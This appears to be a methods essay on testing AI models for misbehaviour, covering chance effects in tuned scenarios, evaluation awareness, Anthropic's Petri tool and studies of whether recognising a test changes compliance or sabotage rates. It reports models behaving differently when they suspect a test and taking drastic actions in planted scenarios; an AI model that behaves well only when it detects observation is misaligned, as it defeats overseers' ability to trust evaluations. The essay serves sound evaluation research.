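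Chance alone can make a threat in a scenario appear to increase misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in each of 20 versions of a scenario, and the tester runs each version 50 times. Each version will show the behaviour once on average, but the probability that at least one version shows it three or more times, a rate of 6% or higher, is about 80%. If the tester picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the expected rate is 2%. The threat then appears to have at least tripled the rate, although it had no effect.

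Rerunning the chosen version with the threat would expose a lucky result, but it would not help if the tester had selected details that work only alongside the threat. For example, a sentence about an urgent deadline might make the model careless only when the same paragraph mentions the model's replacement. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and kept those that raised the average rate across all of them.

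This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but the researchers still designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour. The odds ratios may not apply to ordinary use, and the absolute rates are weak evidence about it, as with the tests from Anthropic's Bloom. A tester who wants to explain a behaviour can write down the comparison in advance, tune the scenario on one set of configurations and run the comparison on new ones.

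### Cues that reveal a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. A tester can reduce this risk by making the scenario more realistic, but some cues that reveal the test can't be removed without changing what it measures.

Petri is an Anthropic tool in which a tester model follows a short description of a scenario and plays the user and any software. *Petri 2.0* (2026) borrows a distinction from Souly and colleagues between two kinds of cues that can suggest to a model that it is being tested. Some cues come from the task. For example, a test of whether a model misuses secret information has to give it secret information, although few real users would. Other cues come from the surroundings and are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly,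 software that returns inconsistent results or an obviously planted opportunity for wrongdoing.

Souly and colleagues argue that cues from the task need not make a test unrepresentative. If a model is given the same kind of task in real use, the same cues will suggest a test there too, so its behaviour in the test is still representative. This argument holds only if the tasks are similar, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the risks they test for arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

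To separate the two kinds of cue, they also summarized the tasks in records of real coding work at the institute and had the tester simulate the same tasks. Models then had to say which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios, run in the same simulated surroundings, were still easier to recognize as tests, so much of the remaining difference probably came from the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly attributes awareness more to the plausibility of the task than to the realism of the scenario.

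Anthropic made two changes to Petri. People rewrote the scenario descriptions to include more concrete background, which left the tester less room to invent implausible details. A second model checked each of the tester's steps and sent it back to be rewritten if it seemed unrealistic. On Claude models, the new descriptions alone reduced awareness by a median of 21.7%, the checks alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a rate of 30% would fall to about 16%.

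However, the changes also made the planted opportunities to misbehave less prominent by placing them later and among more mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. People who read the transcripts found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. A model can therefore misbehave less often because it didn't notice the opportunity.

Counting the runs in which the model noticed the opportunity helps to show whether it has become less likely to misuse opportunities or just notices fewer of them. Suppose a model notices the opportunity in 80 of 100 runs and misuses it in 8. After the changes, it notices the opportunity in 50 of 100 runs and misuses it in 5. The overall rate of misuse has fallen from 8% to 5%, but the rate among runs where the model noticed the opportunity is still 10%. Testers can record whether the model noticed the opportunity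 without drawing its attention to it, for example by logging whether the model opened the file that contains it.

### Measuring awareness

Petri's figures cover only awareness that the model states. A judge model reads the reasoning and looks for statements such as "this may be a test", so its instructions have to define what counts. The judge prompt in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) excludes ordinary replies, such as an offer to help with the task, and requires clear evidence that the model recognizes an assessment. Even then, a model may suspect that a user is testing its limits, which is different from recognizing a researcher's test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it took them as tests of its boundaries, so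 an average over both kinds could hide two large and opposite effects.

Some testers also rewind a conversation and try again when the model mentions a test, so one conversation can have several branches. If a model mentions a test in the first two of three branches but not the third, its rate is 0 by the last branch, 1 if any branch counts and 2/3 on average. Souly and colleagues report all three. The last-branch rate alone would mostly measure how well the tester had hidden the signs of a test.

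A model that rarely says it is being tested may still recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Asking afterwards, however, may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

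Internal measurements don't settle the matter either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. A simple statistical reading of that activity could partly separate test prompts from real users' prompts in every model. But it barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's responses didn't mention one. Such readings may also be detecting the format of a prompt rather than whether it is a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that they overwhelmingly picked up the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

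### Whether awareness changes the result

The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from changing that awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been improving its behaviour. But these features may have other uses, such as helping the model notice fraud, so suppressing them could cause misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

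Comparisons between responses are easier to make but harder to interpret. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a forum post, summarizes a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. About 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test, and those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others. Some of this difference may come from the requests themselves, since an obviously harmful request makes both suspicion and refusal more likely. The post therefore recommends comparing responses to the same prompt. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by at most about 1 percentage point, because 6% of 18 is 1.08. Unstated awareness could add to that, but these figures don't measure how much.

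In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt instead. They gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests with different statements about the situation. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. Nayan and colleagues treat the first result as evidence that models behave more safely in tests. But if recognizing a test made models cautious, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. A simpler explanation is that either statement makes the request seem more serious.

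The choice of checker affected the results as much as the wording did. With a judge model, 21 of the 140 effects on individual models were statistically significant, but with a keyword search only one was. In a separate experiment on one model, presenting a task as hypothetical lowered clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, mostly by turning them into ambiguous responses. Compliance stayed almost the same (11.2% and 11.4%), so a tester who measured only refusals would have overstated the loss of safety.

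Other work on open-weight models points to small effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted statements of test awareness into models' reasoning or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of naturally occurring responses, because the researchers controlled which reasoning mentioned a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) left out every response that its judge had flagged for awareness. The effect under study remained, and in some models it grew, for example from 0.075 to 0.084 in GLM 5.2. Leaving out responses can bias the remainder, but the result suggests that awareness is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

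*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a broader comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 percent. Large effects can also arise by chance in a small sample. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace*, another forum post, reports a 22-point effect of stated awareness that disappeared in a new sample tested under a preregistered plan.

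These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can recognize a test without acting on that recognition. The small effects come mostly from open-weight models, many of which seldom mention tests. These effects are weak evidence about closed models such as Claude, which mention tests more often and which outsiders can't alter internally. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a good reason to keep measuring awareness in closed models, but testers can't use it to correct another model's score.

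A tester can measure the effect of stated context on a particular test by running four versions of the same prompts. One adds nothing, and the others each add a sentence of similar length:

> A grader will assess your response.

> This request comes from a real user.

> This message was sent on a weekday.

If only the grader sentence changes the behaviour, the model is probably responding to the mention of assessment. If the grader and real-user sentences change it in the same direction and the weekday sentence does not, the added seriousness is the more likely cause. If all three change it equally, the model may be reacting to any added text. These sentences can't show whether the model had already recognized the original prompt as a test, so the tester still needs to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in a sample of real use.
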